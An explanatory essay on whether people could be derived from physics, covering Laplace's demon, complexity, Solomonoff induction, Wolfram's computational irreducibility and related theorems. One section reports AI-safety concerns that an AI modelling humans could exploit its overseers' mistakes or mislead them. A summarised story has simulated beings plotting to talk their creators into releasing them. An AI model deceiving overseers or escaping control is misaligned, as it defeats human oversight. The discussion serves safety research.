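# Could human beings be derived from the laws of physics? Computational irreducibility and the limits of first-principles reasoning

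## What deriving people from physical law would involve

Physics describes matter with a short list of laws, and a human body consists of matter. Nobody has found an electron in a human brain that behaves differently from an electron in a rock. Deriving human beings from these laws would mean calculating that they would exist, and what they would be like, without ever having come across one. Philosophers argued over whether this was possible long before there were computers. Chemists and biologists now have evidence about parts of the question, and some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have a practical reason to want an answer.

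### Laplace's demon

The best-known picture of such a reasoner comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of everything in it at one instant, and that was vast enough to analyse all that information. Nothing in the past or the future would be uncertain to this intelligence. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

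Roger Joseph Boscovich, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher, published the idea 56 years before Laplace's essay. Kožnjak (2015), in *Who let the demon out?*, judges Boscovich's version more precise and complete. Boscovich's imagined mind knows the position, velocity and direction of every point, while Laplace mentions only forces and positions. Without velocities, these are not enough to determine how things will move in Newton's mechanics.

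Laplace meant the picture to cover people as well as planets. He wrote that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it, and that a single molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's orbit, with only our ignorance making the two look different. His evidence came from astronomy. Alexis Clairaut had calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet, and had predicted its closest approach to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace reports that observation confirmed the date. The comet actually made its closest approach in the middle of March, but an error of a few weeks is small for an orbit of some 76 years. The comet was also an unusually easy case, because it was a small body moving through nearly empty space, only a few large planets disturbed it much, and there were records of its returns in 1531, 1607 and 1682.

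The demon needs complete laws, a complete starting state and unlimited powers of calculation. Each of these is a problem for any real reasoner.

The laws of physics may leave some events to chance, as quantum mechanics does on many interpretations. If so, even Laplace's demon could calculate only probabilities.

The laws of physics do not supply the starting state, which physicists call the initial conditions, so someone has to measure it or assume it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Mary, who looks up one clear night, notices the blue light of Sirius, and decides to stay outside a bit longer. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix her decision, because the light she saw was still outside the solar system then. Fixing what Mary does a month ahead requires the state of everything within a light-month of her. By the same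 arithmetic, fixing the roughly four billion years of life on Earth requires the state of everything within four billion light-years, even before allowing for the expansion of space. That state must also be known in extreme detail. In *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* (2025), the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin points out that no one could measure the exact state of the gas in a single box without massively disturbing it, and he lists this among five reasons why no scientist has ever been, or ever will be, Laplace's demon.

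Calculation is no easier. Maudlin notes that humans cannot calculate in full detail how even three bodies move under mutual gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states that no finite intelligence could have the computing power to predict the actual future of a world like ours, and that even an infinite one could not if it were part of that world.

A superintelligence, meaning a reasoner far better than any human at every kind of thinking, would still be a physical system with finite computing power, unlike the demon. People still dispute whether it would need the demon's powers to reach the interesting conclusions or could reach them with far less.

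### From particles to people

In 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, remarked that physicists now knew the laws behind a large part of physics and "the whole of chemistry". The only difficulty, he said in the passage reproduced on a University of Rochester physics course page, was that applying those laws exactly led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". In his view, then, physicists had the laws the demon would use for these subjects but could not do its calculations. People who cite Dirac often leave out his next point, a call for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atomic systems without too much computation.

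His remark covers chemistry. A derivation of people would have to go a long way further:

- Particles to molecules. From the behaviour of nuclei and electrons, work out which atoms bind together, in what shapes, and how fast they react.
- Molecules to proteins and cells. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules (amino acids) that folds up, and its folded shape largely decides what it does. A cell contains thousands of kinds of protein, along with membranes and DNA, all reacting at once.
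- Cells to evolution. Cells copy themselves with errors, some variants leave more descendants than others, and over billions of years the population changes.
- Evolution to brains. Some lineages acquire nerve cells, and one of them ends up with a brain of about 86 billion.
- Brains to human beings, with their languages, wants, friendships and mistakes.

Up to the level of the cell, the problem is to work out how larger and larger arrangements of atoms behave. Evolution poses a different kind of problem because it is a history, and a calculation of it would have to follow, or find some way to skip, an enormous number of individual births and deaths. Brains are again arrangements of atoms, but they are products of that history.

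Physicists say that a calculation proceeds from first principles when it uses only the basic equations and constants of physics, with nothing fitted to measurements of the thing it predicts. A biologist who measures the properties of living cells and then calculates how a tissue will grow has done something useful, but has not derived the tissue from physics, because the measurements replace the steps from physical law to cells.

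Maudlin argues that, by this strict standard, no derivation in the history of physics has ever reached the inside of the human skull. His example is a cannonball and a musket ball dropped together. Newton's laws, with some simplification, imply that they land together. Nobody can continue the calculation to the light that bounces off the cannonball, a bystander's eye and retina, and the activity in the visual cortex. Physicists can still test their theories because they compare the calculated motion of the ball directly with reports about the ball, without including the bystander's brain.

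Maudlin makes this point in an argument about how quantum theory connects with evidence, and he is not discussing superintelligence. But it usefully corrects the idea that physics has already explained people and only the details remain. Physiologists have calculated the nerve impulse from equations since the 1950s, but those equations contain constants that their inventors fitted to measurements on squid nerve fibres, so the calculations start well above the level of fundamental physics.

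The record shows what human scientists have managed with human brains and the computers of their day, and a much better reasoner might manage more. Maudlin also has in mind a further gap, between the physical state of a brain and the conscious experience that goes with it. This is the mind–body problem, and it is not obvious that any amount of computing would help with it. A reasoner could in principle derive everything people do and say without solving it. For most of the dispute about physics and people, though, it is enough to consider what people do and say.

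### Fixed, affordable, general or particular

Much of the disagreement about whether physics could yield people comes from running together questions that have separate answers.

One question, that of determinism, is whether the laws and the starting state fix a fact at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls a world deterministic if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go from then on. This definition makes no reference to a reasoner. Maudlin similarly reads Laplace and Boscovich's demon as a colourful way to describe the mathematical form of the laws, which doesn't show what anyone could predict. Someone who says that people are derivable "in principle" has usually established only determinism.

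A separate question is whether a reasoner could calculate the fact in a practical number of steps. Computer scientists look at how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. A method that takes *n*³ steps runs in polynomial time, because *n* is raised to a fixed power. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps runs in exponential time, because *n* is in the exponent, so the number of steps doubles each time *n* increases by one.

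| *n* | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 10³⁰ |
| 300 | 27,000,000 | about 10⁹⁰ |

At *n* = 10, the two methods take about the same number of steps. At *n* = 100, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish the polynomial method almost instantly but need about 40,000 years for the exponential one. At *n* = 300, the exponential method takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰. A computer a million times as fast could solve problems a hundred times as large with the polynomial method, but with the exponential method it could add only about 20 to *n*.

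Exponential growth becomes a problem early in the derivation of people from particles. Writing out the full joint quantum state of *n* particles, each with two possible states, takes 2ⁿ numbers, so a complete description is already out of reach for 300 particles. This is Dirac's difficulty in modern terms. It rules out calculating with the full state written out, but an approximation that needs less computation may still be accurate enough.

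A computation can be infeasible even if the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of atoms. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so an algorithm whose steps grow as the cube of that number would need more than 10⁸³ of them. Deriving people from physics with a feasible amount of computation would therefore require a method that does not track every atom, rather than a more efficient way of tracking them all.

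One could try to derive a kind of thing or one particular history. For example, snow crystals have six-fold symmetry because of the shape of water molecules and the way they stack as they freeze. To derive the outline of one particular flake, one would also need the temperature and humidity of the air at every point along its fall.

Claims about people range over the same scale, from general to particular. The general end includes the claim that living things need a source of energy. The middle includes the claim that evolution will sometimes produce animals that live in groups and keep track of one another's intentions. The claim that such animals will have five fingers on each hand is more particular, and the claim that one of them will write an essay on probability in 1814 is at the far end. An optimist who says that a superintelligence could derive human beings may be thinking of the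 middle of this range, while a sceptic who calls this absurd is thinking of the far end, so they can both be right.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. On Laplace's assumptions, the laws determine the path of every molecule in a box of gas, but nobody could calculate those paths in practice. The pressure of the gas is easy to calculate because, as Maudlin explains, statistical methods give near-certain predictions about averages without following any exact path. The behavior of large groups can be predictable even when no law determines each individual event. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing determines which atom in a radioactive sample will decay next, yet physicists can predict very accurately when half of a large sample will have decayed.

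### Why AI safety researchers ask

The question has practical importance for AI safety because some people in the field have proposed keeping powerful AI systems ignorant of human beings. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that an AI with a good psychological model of people could use it to find the mistakes its overseers are likely to make, and that its designs would be harder to audit because it could produce things that look good to people but are not. The paper favors more work on systems without such models. STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools for inspecting its internal workings to check that it thinks about nothing else. The main counterargument in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is that human oversight of an AI's thinking tends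 to teach the AI about humans, so a developer who wants to keep it ignorant has to give up much of that oversight. *Thoughts on Human Models* also concedes that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who set them. Deriving people from physics would give the system another source of information about them, one that no filtering of the training data could remove, because physics is exactly what the system is there to learn. How serious a problem this would be depends on how much computation the derivation takes and how particular the result has to be. An AI trying to mislead its overseers would have little use for any one person's biography, but general facts about how evolved, social animals reason and where they go wrong might help it somewhat.

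## The view that a superintelligence could work people out from physics

The best-known case for the optimistic view is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people of Einstein's ability are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, one per second, and each flicker carries one bit of a message. After 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half, the flickering stops. The bits form a picture, 512 cells wide and 256 high, of a world with different physics from ours. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that.

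Between pictures, the humans guard against theories that merely fit the data they already have. They show gifted students the top 32 rows of a picture and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. The second picture rules out one of the two leading theories. The third shows objects changing speed and forces a major revision of the surviving theory. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

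Thousands of years later, the pictures show aliens with tentacles trying to teach the humans their word for "rock". The humans conclude that the aliens are not very bright. Evolutionary psychologists work out how evolution could have let such slow minds build a technological civilisation, guess at the aliens' psychology, and plan how to persuade them to let humanity out of what is evidently a simulation. The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens for the people who built it.

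Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, and would be directly considering it, though perhaps not as the leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky decided both what the message contained and how well the humans decoded it, so their success is not evidence that anyone could do the same. The humans work out the physics from a handful of pictures, but they learn about the aliens by observing them. By the time the psychologists start work, humanity has been watching for millennia, at one picture every ten years, and has seen the aliens move objects around and make signs. The psychologists, who already know the theory of evolution, reason backwards from this behaviour to its causes. The story is about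 how much a strong reasoner could infer from very little evidence, whereas deriving people from physical law alone would mean doing so without any.

### How much evidence could teach an ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, each bit of evidence can remove at most half of the remaining probability. Picking out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones therefore takes at least 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. He objects when people assume that because a limit exists, it must be near human performance.

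He locates the limit using Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a string of bits. A program *k* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, which halves with each extra bit, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The reasoner runs all the programs, discards those whose output conflicts with the data, and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest.

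Suppose the data so far are 0101 and so on for 100 bits. A program that prints "01" forever might be 20 bits long. Another program could list those 100 bits and then print only 1s, but it would be more than 100 bits long. Both match the data, but the short one has at least 2⁸⁰ times the weight, so the reasoner expects the pattern to continue.

The method learns quickly. Suppose a *k*-bit program generates the data. Each time the vote mispredicts a bit, the reasoner discards the programs that voted for the wrong answer, which hold at least half the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2⁻ᵏ, the weight of the true program, so the vote can be wrong at most *k* times, however long the data run.

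The argument therefore relies heavily on the laws being short. If the laws of physics took 10,000 bits to write as a program (an illustrative figure, since nobody has a firm one), the first alien picture would contain about 400 times as many bits as the laws. But a program that reproduces the view from one webcam also has to specify how the universe started and where in it the webcam is, and these parts could be much longer than the laws.

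Yudkowsky suggests that a reasoner with infinite computing power would simulate every universe with simple physics, look for those containing an Earth where the stars flicker in the observed order, and learn from what else those universes have in common. Such a reasoner could also derive people by simulating universes until some contained people. Yudkowsky adds that doing this literally would create every sentient being that a computer can simulate, which he thinks hardly ethical.

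The conclusion requires that a computer can simulate physics at all. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes this as a widely accepted conjecture with some dissenters. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can reproduce. Most people on every side of the dispute over whether humans could be derived from physics accept the conjecture.

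They do not accept that any of this is computationally practical. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible programs of 300 bits, or about 10⁹⁰, and a program that simulated a universe would have to run through billions of years of history. No real machine could carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever without printing the next bit and there is no general way to tell which. Genewein and colleagues note that approximations exist and improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for modest gains. Yudkowsky says he would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to using its evidence efficiently.

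### Reasoning without a full simulation

The practical case for the optimistic view is therefore that a clever reasoner would not need to simulate a universe, because it would find abstractions that skip most of the work, as scientists do. Darwin worked out natural selection without knowing what genes are made of. The humans in Yudkowsky's story search for simple equations that predict the next picture instead of running every possible universe. More recently, DeepMind's program AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, although it learned from shapes that biologists had measured.

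In the comments under *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, an April 2026 LessWrong post by RobertM, one reader asked what it means to need an experiment, in principle, if the laws of physics fit on a postcard. The reader argued that once experiments have pinned down the laws, further experiments are a way to save on computing. Another reader replied that experiments also teach us contingent facts, such as how biology works. One participant added that a reasoner with enormous computing power would still need to know what a dog is to say anything useful about it.

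An AI might not find new abstractions as readily as the optimists expect. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis they call the abstraction barrier, that systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to go beyond human concepts. They think it highly improbable that a current type of model, trained on just as much text but only the science from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. This is a judgement about current training methods, and nobody has tested it at full scale. A superintelligence would by definition be good at forming concepts, whatever method produced it. But the argument does show that the optimists are assuming this ability and cannot infer it from the amount of computing power AI systems have.

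### From atoms to social minds

A superintelligence might proceed as follows if it had the laws of physics and their measured constants, such as the mass of the electron.

A superintelligence could start with chemistry. It could calculate from quantum mechanics, with no further measurements, that a carbon atom forms up to four strong bonds and that carbon atoms link into long chains, which makes carbon good material for large and varied molecules. It could also use nuclear physics and the theory of stars to work out roughly which elements are common. But the temperature, water and minerals of any particular planet are initial conditions, so it would have to measure them or else work through a wide range of possible planets.

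Next it would need something that copies itself. The argument from physics is weakest here, because nobody knows how often lifeless chemistry produces a self-copying system, and there are far too many possible reactions to search one by one. Without data, a reasoner could conclude only that life will begin somewhere if the chance per planet is not too small compared with the number of planets. However, an AI would know from the start that it is running on a computer. Computers do not form by themselves, so something in its universe was able to build one.

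Once there are copiers that make occasional errors and compete for limited resources, natural selection follows logically, whatever the copiers are made of. The reasoner can then work out how a variant spreads without tracking individual births and deaths. If one variant leaves 1% more descendants per generation than its rivals, its numbers relative to theirs grow by a factor of 1.01 each generation, or about 21,000 over a thousand generations. A variant that starts as one in 10,000 of a large population will then make up about two-thirds of it, unless it dies out by chance while it is rare. A simulation would have to track millions of creatures to show this. But the calculation works only if the variants and their advantages are already known. It does not predict which mutations will occur, and following evolution in enough detail to find out would take vastly more computation.

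Some features of social minds may follow from similar reasoning. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* measures how closely related they are. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the gene tends to spread when the benefit is more than twice the cost. A reasoner that had never met an animal could discover this rule and expect creatures that live with their kin to favour them. It might also expect animals that meet repeatedly to remember who cheated them, and those with enough brainpower to try to predict and sometimes deceive one another.

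This would be a derivation of something like people, partway between the general and the particular. It would not include details such as two sexes, two hands, music or the fear of snakes. Yudkowsky's fictional psychologists do infer details of this kind, concluding that the aliens reproduce asexually and occasionally exchange genetic material and the contents of their brains. But they do so by asking which history would best explain their observations.

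A real AI would rarely have to take these steps without data, because the physics it learned would come from human books. Physics books measure time in seconds, and 86,400 seconds make a day on the writers' planet. They give the strength of gravity at its surface and the normal pressure of its air. A common temperature scale puts the freezing point of water at 0 and its boiling point at 100. The writers count in tens, which suggests that they have ten fingers. A strong reasoner could combine these hints with general arguments about evolution and get much further than it would with either alone. This is probably the most realistic version of the optimistic view, and it matters for proposals to keep an AI ignorant of people by training it on science alone.

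### Two apples and a webcam

The most detailed reply to Yudkowsky is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (titotal, 2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He took Yudkowsky to be claiming that a superintelligence would consider Newton's theory of gravity highly probable after seeing three frames of a falling apple, and general relativity fairly likely after seeing one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass.

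In Newton's theory every mass attracts every other, but a film of two apples falling side by side shows them moving in the same direction at the same rate, not towards each other. To explain this with Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose an unseen object some 10²⁵ times as massive as an apple. It would also have simpler explanations to consider, such as that the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship or that the ground might pull on everything equally.

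titotal also calculated how strongly the apples attract each other, for two apples of 0.1 kg that are half a metre apart. His figures contain a mistake. The force is Gm²/r², where G is the gravitational constant, *m* the mass of each apple and *r* the distance between them. This comes to about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, close to his rounded 2 × 10⁻¹². The acceleration is the force divided by the mass, but he gives the same number for both, as if each apple weighed a kilogram. That makes his acceleration more than ten times too small.

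| Two 0.1 kg apples, 0.5 m apart | titotal | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they collide, with no other forces | 5 days | about 1.2 days |

The correction doesn't change his conclusion. If an apple 8 centimetres wide spans 200 pixels, each pixel covers 0.4 millimetres, about 300,000 times the distance that an apple moves towards its neighbour in ten seconds. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, billions of times the attraction between the two apples. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, but he needed a special balance, very heavy weights and protection from draughts.

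Distinguishing general relativity from Newton's theory is harder still. Astronomers needed many decades of precise observations of Mercury, which revealed a discrepancy in its orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century (titotal gives 38, an early estimate), and photographs of starlight passing the Sun during an eclipse. titotal then reveals that the apple and grass in his post are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory of gravity.

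His argument against the strong claim is convincing, but Yudkowsky makes a weaker one, that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration. A reasoner that considers every simple theory will consider general relativity, but having it on a very long list of candidates is not yet usable knowledge.

More importantly, titotal contests the step from data to laws, whereas someone who wants to derive people already has the laws and must work out the world from them. His objection still applies wherever that second step requires data. A reasoner would have to observe a planet's chemistry and the accidents of its evolution, and titotal argues that no amount of intelligence can replace an observation that nobody has made. He also points out that more data need not mean more information. For example, a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains no information about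 the scene. The webcam example was a poor choice for Yudkowsky's larger argument, since an AI that had read a few physics books would have far better evidence.

### What AI developers expect

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to speed up science enormously but does not expect it to replace observation. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the good that powerful AI could do, he rejects both the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps when other things are in short supply.

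His list of those other things includes the speed of the outside world (cells and animals run at their own speed), the need for data, constraints from humans, the laws of physics, and what he calls intrinsic complexity. The last of these covers chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow so fast that even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. In an interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, which a reader quotes under RobertM's post, Amodei grants that intelligence goes a very long way in chess and Go, but he thinks the real world has many more limits. He says that in some biology problems "you just have to try things".

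Amodei thinks AI could get around many of these limits in time. In biology, though, he puts much of his hope in discoveries that overcome complexity and the shortage of data, which are often better tools for measuring living things and intervening in them, such as genome sequencing. He expects AI to learn about living things faster by observing them in better ways, so his optimism doesn't support the idea that it could work them out from physics.

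Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind come closer to the optimistic view. They list limits on any superintelligence, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed for computation, the imprecision of all measurements, and the mathematical difficulty of certain problems. But they doubt that we can infer much from these limits about what a superintelligence could do in practice, and they give the simulation of a full human brain as one example of a question the limits leave open. Perfect play in chess would require searching more positions than any computer could handle, so a superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess. This hardly matters, because approximate methods play extremely well with a tiny fraction of the computation.

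The dispute is over whether people are like chess in this respect. Ruling out a derivation of people would require proof that the problem is hard and that it has no good approximations. Genewein and colleagues say that current theory has far fewer results of the second kind. They also suspect that, for many problems of interest, there may be no quick way for optimists or sceptics to find out in advance whether a good approximation exists or how much computation it would need. One would have to find the approximations and run them.

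## The view that some processes can only be known by running them

The optimistic case depends on shortcuts. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, has argued since the 1980s that most complicated processes have no shortcut to their full outcome. He holds that finding out how such a process ends takes about as many steps as the process itself, and that greater intelligence does not help. He calls this property computational irreducibility. If the history of life on Earth has it, a superintelligence could learn that history only by simulating it step by step or by looking at the result.

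### Two rules worked by hand

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, which John von Neumann and Stanisław Ulam invented in the 1940s to simulate self-reproduction. The simplest kind, the elementary cellular automaton, is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule's number encodes these eight choices. With black as 1 and white as 0, Rule 30's choices for the combinations from 111 down to 000 are 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

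Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Under Rule 30, the new cell is left XOR (centre OR right), where XOR means "one or the other but not both". So if the cell or its right neighbour is black, the new cell takes the opposite colour to the left neighbour, and otherwise it copies the left neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, the two rules give these rows:

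| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a formula, which comes from Pascal's triangle. Every number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, and that sum is odd exactly when one of the two is odd and the other even. Rule 90 applies the same condition, with black cells in place of odd numbers. Row 4 of the triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, where only the ends are odd, and in step 4 of the automaton only the ends are black. In general, the cell *x* places to the right of the centre at step *t* is black when *t* + *x* is even and the binomial coefficient C(*t*, *k*), with *k* = (*t* + *x*)/2, is odd.

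We can tell whether that enormous number is odd without calculating it. It is odd exactly when *t* has a 1 in every binary place where *k* has a 1. For the cell 48,576 places to the right of the centre at step 1,000,000, *k* is 524,288, or 2¹⁹, which in binary is a 1 followed by nineteen 0s. One million also has 20 binary digits, so it has a 1 in the same place, and the cell is black. Running the automaton that far would take about 10¹² cell updates.

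Nobody has a formula like this for Rule 30. The trick for Rule 90 works because XOR behaves like the addition of odd and even numbers, but Rule 30 also uses OR, which does not. The centre column of Rule 30 starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and nobody has found a pattern in it. Wolfram counted 500,768 black cells among its first million in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no pair of neighbouring columns can repeat for ever, but Wolfram knew of no proof that the centre column alone never does. He reported in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) that it does not become periodic in its first billion steps.

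The third prize question, according to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in rule 30 contest*, is whether computing the *n*th cell of the column takes at least on the order of *n* steps. Running the automaton to that cell takes about *n*² steps. So even a proof that the answer is yes would not rule out a method that takes a million steps where the automaton takes a trillion.

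### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram made his general claim in a 1985 physics paper and developed it in *A New Kind of Science*. He treats every natural process as a computation that takes the present state as input and produces a later state as output. He bases his claim on what he calls the principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost any process that is not obviously simple is as sophisticated a computation as any other. Wolfram (2017), in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View*, allows that Rule 30 might have been a simpler kind of computation than a hurricane or the activity in his own brain, but under the principle they are all equally sophisticated. A predictor is also a computing system, so Wolfram reasons that if it is no more sophisticated than the process it predicts, it cannot reach the result in fewer steps than the process takes.

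The principle is a conjecture. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, a critique of irreducibility, the philosopher of science Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) notes that very few automata have been proved universal, meaning able to carry out any computation given the right starting state. The last step of the argument is also doubtful, because universality concerns what a system can compute, not how fast someone else could find the outcome of a particular run. For example, a laptop is universal, but if its program adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time, anyone who knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can get the answer, 500,000,500,000, in three operations.

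In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram answers the title's question with a firm no, but he also holds that every irreducible process contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", which are aspects of the process that someone can work out with limited effort. He thinks science has mostly kept to such pockets and that AI may help to find more of them.

Wolfram also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of how one cellular automaton evolves. The network received the top half of a run and had to predict the bottom half. It got the simple regions right and the complicated ones only vaguely right, and by the end of training it seemed unlikely to get much better. The experiment tested only one small network that learned from examples, so it is weak evidence that no shortcut exists. Wolfram noticed a few sudden improvements during training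 and could not rule out more.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram applied the principle to minds with far more than the roughly 10¹⁴ connections of a human brain. He thinks there would be little to say about such minds if computation in general were all that mattered, since our brains are already past the low threshold beyond which all systems are computationally equivalent. A superintelligence would then be faster than we are and might know many more pockets of reducibility, but it could not skip the irreducible parts of a computation.

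Wolfram considers the reply that we might only ever care about questions that fall in the pockets, and answers that nature often forces other questions on us. The derivation of people depends heavily on whether the relevant questions fall in pockets. Hamilton's rule about when animals help their relatives does, since a line of algebra gives it without following individual animals, but nobody knows whether the same is true of language.

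### A definition precise enough to use

In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), the physicist Hervé Zwirn and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye tried to express Wolfram's idea mathematically. They point out a problem with calling an automaton irreducible if the only way to reach row *n* is to compute all the rows before it. A programmer could compute a slightly altered version of every row and correct only the last one. This would save no work, but the automaton would no longer count as irreducible under that definition.

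Their definition closes this loophole:

- An enumerating program computes row 1, row 2 and so on, in order, up to row *n*. Let *T*(*n*) be the time that the fastest such program takes.
- An approximation of an enumerating program produces a series of intermediate results in the same order. A single extra program can turn each of these into the true row in much less time than *T*(*n*)/*n*, the average time per row.
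- An automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that gives the right row for every *n* is an approximation of this kind.

They then prove that no program can compute the rows of an irreducible automaton faster than the best enumerating program by more than a constant factor. By the definition, any program that gives the right rows has intermediate results close to every earlier row, so one can add the extra program and print all those rows on the way. The additions take much less than *T*(*n*) in total. The combined program enumerates the rows and therefore needs at least *T*(*n*), so the original program must have needed about that long too. The constant factor is unavoidable because a machine can always pack several cells into one symbol and handle them together.

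The paper proves what follows if a process is irreducible, but leaves open whether any process is. Its candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110, factorials, powers of two written in decimal, and the *n*th prime number. Some of these are already known to have shortcuts. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, observes that one can find 3²ⁿ by multiplying 3ⁿ by itself, without computing all the powers in between. With fast multiplication, the same method yields a large power of two in far fewer steps than listing every smaller one. Number theorists can also count the primes below a limit without listing them, which gives a shortcut to the *n*th prime. Rule 30 may be different, but the lack of an obvious shortcut is poor evidence that none exists.

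Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, still describes the irreducibility of Rule 110 as unproved, along with that of Langton's ant. The ant walks on a grid, turning right on black squares and left on white ones, and changes the colour of each square as it leaves. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. Then it starts repeating a 104-step pattern that carries it away in a straight line. Nobody has proved that this must happen, and people discovered it only by running the ant. But once the pattern has begun, anyone can calculate where the ant will be a trillion steps later.

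No one has proved that any natural process is irreducible in Wolfram's sense. Zwirn and Delahaye ask what would follow if the process that led from lifeless matter to life, or from neurons to consciousness, were irreducible. They conclude that there could then be no way to understand life or consciousness, because they take understanding something to mean being able to predict, or at least anticipate, it from its initial conditions. This is a narrow view of understanding. Biologists understand why bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, though they cannot predict which bacterium will mutate.

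The definition also applies to a method that has to work for every *n*. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for any single result, the fastest program is one that just prints the answer. The Earth has had one history, so to call that history irreducible we would have to treat it as a series, such as the state of the planet after *n* steps for every *n*.

### The nearest theorems

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) shows that very simple parts are enough for universality. It assigns three other rules to the cells in a repeating order. Each rule produces only frozen or oscillating patterns by itself, but together they reproduce Rule 110 exactly.

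The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems require long computations. For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in about *n*². The proof constructs a program, D, that takes the *n*-character text of any program P and runs P on that text for up to *n*³ steps. If P gives an answer in that time, D gives the opposite one. Suppose some P always gave the same answers as D in well under *n*³ steps. Given P's text, D would finish running P and give the opposite answer, so the two programs would not always agree. The full theorem allows for the extra steps that D needs to run another program.

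Together with Cook's result, this rules out one kind of shortcut. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that Rule 110 can imitate an ordinary computer with only a polynomial slowdown. Suppose someone had a formula like Rule 90's, one that gave any cell of Rule 110 at step *t*, from any starting row, in a time that grew only polynomially with the width of that row and the number of digits in *t*. They could encode a computation of 2ⁿ steps on an input of length *n* in a starting row, apply the formula, and have the answer in polynomial time. By the time hierarchy theorem, some of these computations cannot be done in polynomial time, so the formula cannot exist. There could still be a formula for particular starting rows, such as a single black cell, and a method that needed only about the square root of *t* steps could exist for every starting row.

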